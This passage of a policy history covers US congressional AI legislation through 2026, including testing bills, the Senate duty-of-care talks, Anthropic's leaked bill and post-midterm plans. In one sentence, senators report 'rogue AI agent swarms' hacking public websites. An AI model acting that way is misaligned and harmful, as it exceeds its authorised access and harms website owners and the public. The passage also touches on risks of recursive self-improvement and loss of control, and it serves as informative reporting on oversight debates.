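On export controls, senators kept to their 2023 positions more firmly than the White House did. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed American engineers with a cheap and capable model, Hawley introduced a bill to end almost all AI trade and joint research with China. He had called for something similar in his principles of June 2023.

That autumn the Senate added a proposal by Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, to its annual defence bill. The proposal would have required chip companies to offer their best products to American buyers before selling them to China. Negotiators dropped it from the final law. In December 2025, as Trump prepared to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China, Chris Coons and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, proposed banning such sales for 30 months.

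Amodei argued in July 2023 that chip controls would give the United States time to adopt strict rules. By the end of 2025 Congress had adopted no such rules, and the president was loosening the controls.

### The bills of 2026

In 2023, senators had seen forged speeches and false polling places, but no example of people losing control of AI. They had examples by September 2026, when Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked into public websites. The two senators asked for a vote on their testing bill and wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also spoken publicly that month about existential risk.

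The table compares the main proposals before Congress that year.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department |
| Secure AI Development Act | Mark Warner | Registration, and access for the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Talks led by Cruz and Klobuchar | A duty to take reasonable precautions, power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws |
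| Great American AI Act, a House draft | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Binding rules for the largest developers, and a three-year freeze on state laws about how AI is built |
| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency |

Warner presented his bill in July, during his campaign for re-election. Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, described it as requiring government testing of the most advanced models. In 2023 Warner had asked whether the public should trust companies to test their own models. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency the model's weights and pay at least $100,000 for each day a model stayed on sale in breach of the rules.

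A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day. Warner's minimum fine would take roughly 7 percent of that, and Hawley and Blumenthal's would take more than 70 percent. For a company ten times larger, the shares fall to about 0.7 and 7 percent, and the company might treat Warner's fine as an ordinary business expense unless the government sought more than the minimum.

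The White House already had a voluntary version of such a review under Executive Order 14409. In August, Warner and four other Democrats complained that the review's standards were opaque and its treatment of new Anthropic and OpenAI models unpredictable (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

In the House, Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had circulated a 269-page discussion draft in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that its binding rules would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. States could still regulate how people use AI but not how companies develop it, and critics thought development mattered most for safety. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Representative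 Obernolte's office, shows that the draft defined acceptable protection against catastrophe by reference to a model's expected benefits. A company could therefore argue that a very useful model should be allowed to carry more risk. Bengio had told senators in 2023 that there should be convincing evidence of safety, however useful the system. By September, Obernolte and Trahan were promoting a comprehensive bill under a shorter name, the Frontier Act.

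### Cruz at the negotiating table

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, judged that the Senate's own bipartisan draft was the most likely to become law in 2026. One of its two negotiators was Cruz, who in September 2023 had opposed new rules and ridiculed warnings of catastrophe.

The senators were debating a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the government could also stop a model's release and that the draft would override state AI laws.

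This differs from a licence because a company would not need permission for each model and would have to justify itself only when asked. It also differs from the duty of care that Blumenthal discussed with IBM's Montgomery in 2023, which he thought injured people could enforce in court. Here the commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would enforce the duty, so its strength would depend on the president. On 14 September Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and added that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. A commerce secretary who agreed with him would presumably seldom ask companies to justify themselves.

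The draft had an obvious attraction for Cruz because it would achieve the override of state laws that he had lost by 99 votes to 1. His change of position is therefore smaller than it looks, though he may still have been sincere about safety.

The override was also the hardest part for safety groups to accept. On 16 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition warned the Senate's leaders that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". It asked for standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state law. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose earlier statement on extinction had not asked for any specific measures.

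Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said that no committee would act before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was "frustrated" and wanted to move forward. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and had signalled that members would leave for a six-week recess without acting.

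Attempts to pass AI bills by unanimous consent failed again. On 30 September, Cruz blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He had stopped Hawley the same way almost three years earlier. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had also blocked Warner's AI safety bill.

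### Anthropic's own bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require a licence for the outside evaluators who test models. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic soon called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

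Bengio and Russell had told senators in 2023 that developers should have to show their systems were safe. Under Anthropic's draft, an official would instead have to prove in court that a model posed an imminent danger, even though it might be too new for anyone to understand. The court requirement would protect a company from a president who wanted to punish it for unrelated reasons, and the Senate negotiators' draft would do this less well. In July 2023, Amodei had asked senators for compulsory tests before release, but he had not asked that the government be required to go to court before banning a model that failed.

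### Talks with China

In April 2023 Jason Matheny of RAND and Mike Rounds both doubted that other countries would join a pause. In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China opened a formal dialogue on AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. He gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this.

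A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and the presidents had given senators no text to consider. The talks also did not replace the older policy of holding China back. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, published an AI plan that month that included stronger export controls.

### Positions kept and changed

By the end of 2026, several senators who questioned witnesses in 2023 had taken new positions, and others had proposed bills to address old complaints.

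| Senator | In 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Preferred lawsuits, then accepted licences as well | Still wants lawsuits, and sponsors tests for loss of control |
| Blumenthal | Wanted an agency with licences, and lawsuits | Sponsors compulsory tests that stop short of a licence |
| Cruz | Opposed new rules and cited China | Negotiates a safety bill, but still blocks new rights to sue |
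| Klobuchar | Asked mostly about elections, scams and news | Negotiates the safety bill with Cruz |
| Durbin | Regretted leaving social media alone | Sponsors product liability for AI |
| Warner | Doubted that companies should test themselves | Sponsors compulsory government testing |
| Blackburn | Asked about privacy and musicians | Led the vote to save state laws, and wants a right to sue over deepfakes |

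Party predicts little in this table. Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation, but both parties were divided internally. The most bitter disputes over lawsuits were among Republicans Cruz, Hawley and Blackburn.

Licensing lost the most support. Altman turned against prior approval, and Romney left the Senate. Hawley and Blumenthal had put licensing first in their 2023 framework but later proposed compulsory testing instead. Compulsory testing is easier to enact because Congress doesn't have to decide how safe a model must be. Congress will eventually have to decide that if it wants to stop a particular model.

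### After the midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) wrote in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Popli (2026) reported in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* that Van Hollen had announced he would run against Schumer for majority leader and had made AI a central issue of the contest.

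John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had attended the forum on national security in December 2023, wrote to both men on 19 November. He said that the Senate was acting too slowly and that the next leader needed a plan for AI from the first day. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he asked for independent evaluation of models, protection against biological and cyber attacks, and perhaps a select committee on AI. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors on their own. Such a ban would go further than the licence to deploy that Smith described, because it would forbid a way of doing research, regardless of what the company later released.

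Van Hollen replied with a plan that combined all three responses of 2023: mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies, liability for developers, and stronger export controls (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also proposed a joint congressional committee. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set up guardrails.

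Schumer's forums became an issue in the contest. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run a research group on AI policy, had written to him in June 2023 objecting to off-the-record meetings. They now said that doing so much of the Senate's work behind closed doors had been a consequential mistake, and asked the next leader not to repeat it.

Whoever wins will need votes from the other party, as Schumer did. Even if the Democrats held 56 seats, the most Hickenlooper expected, they would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a president's veto takes two thirds of both chambers.
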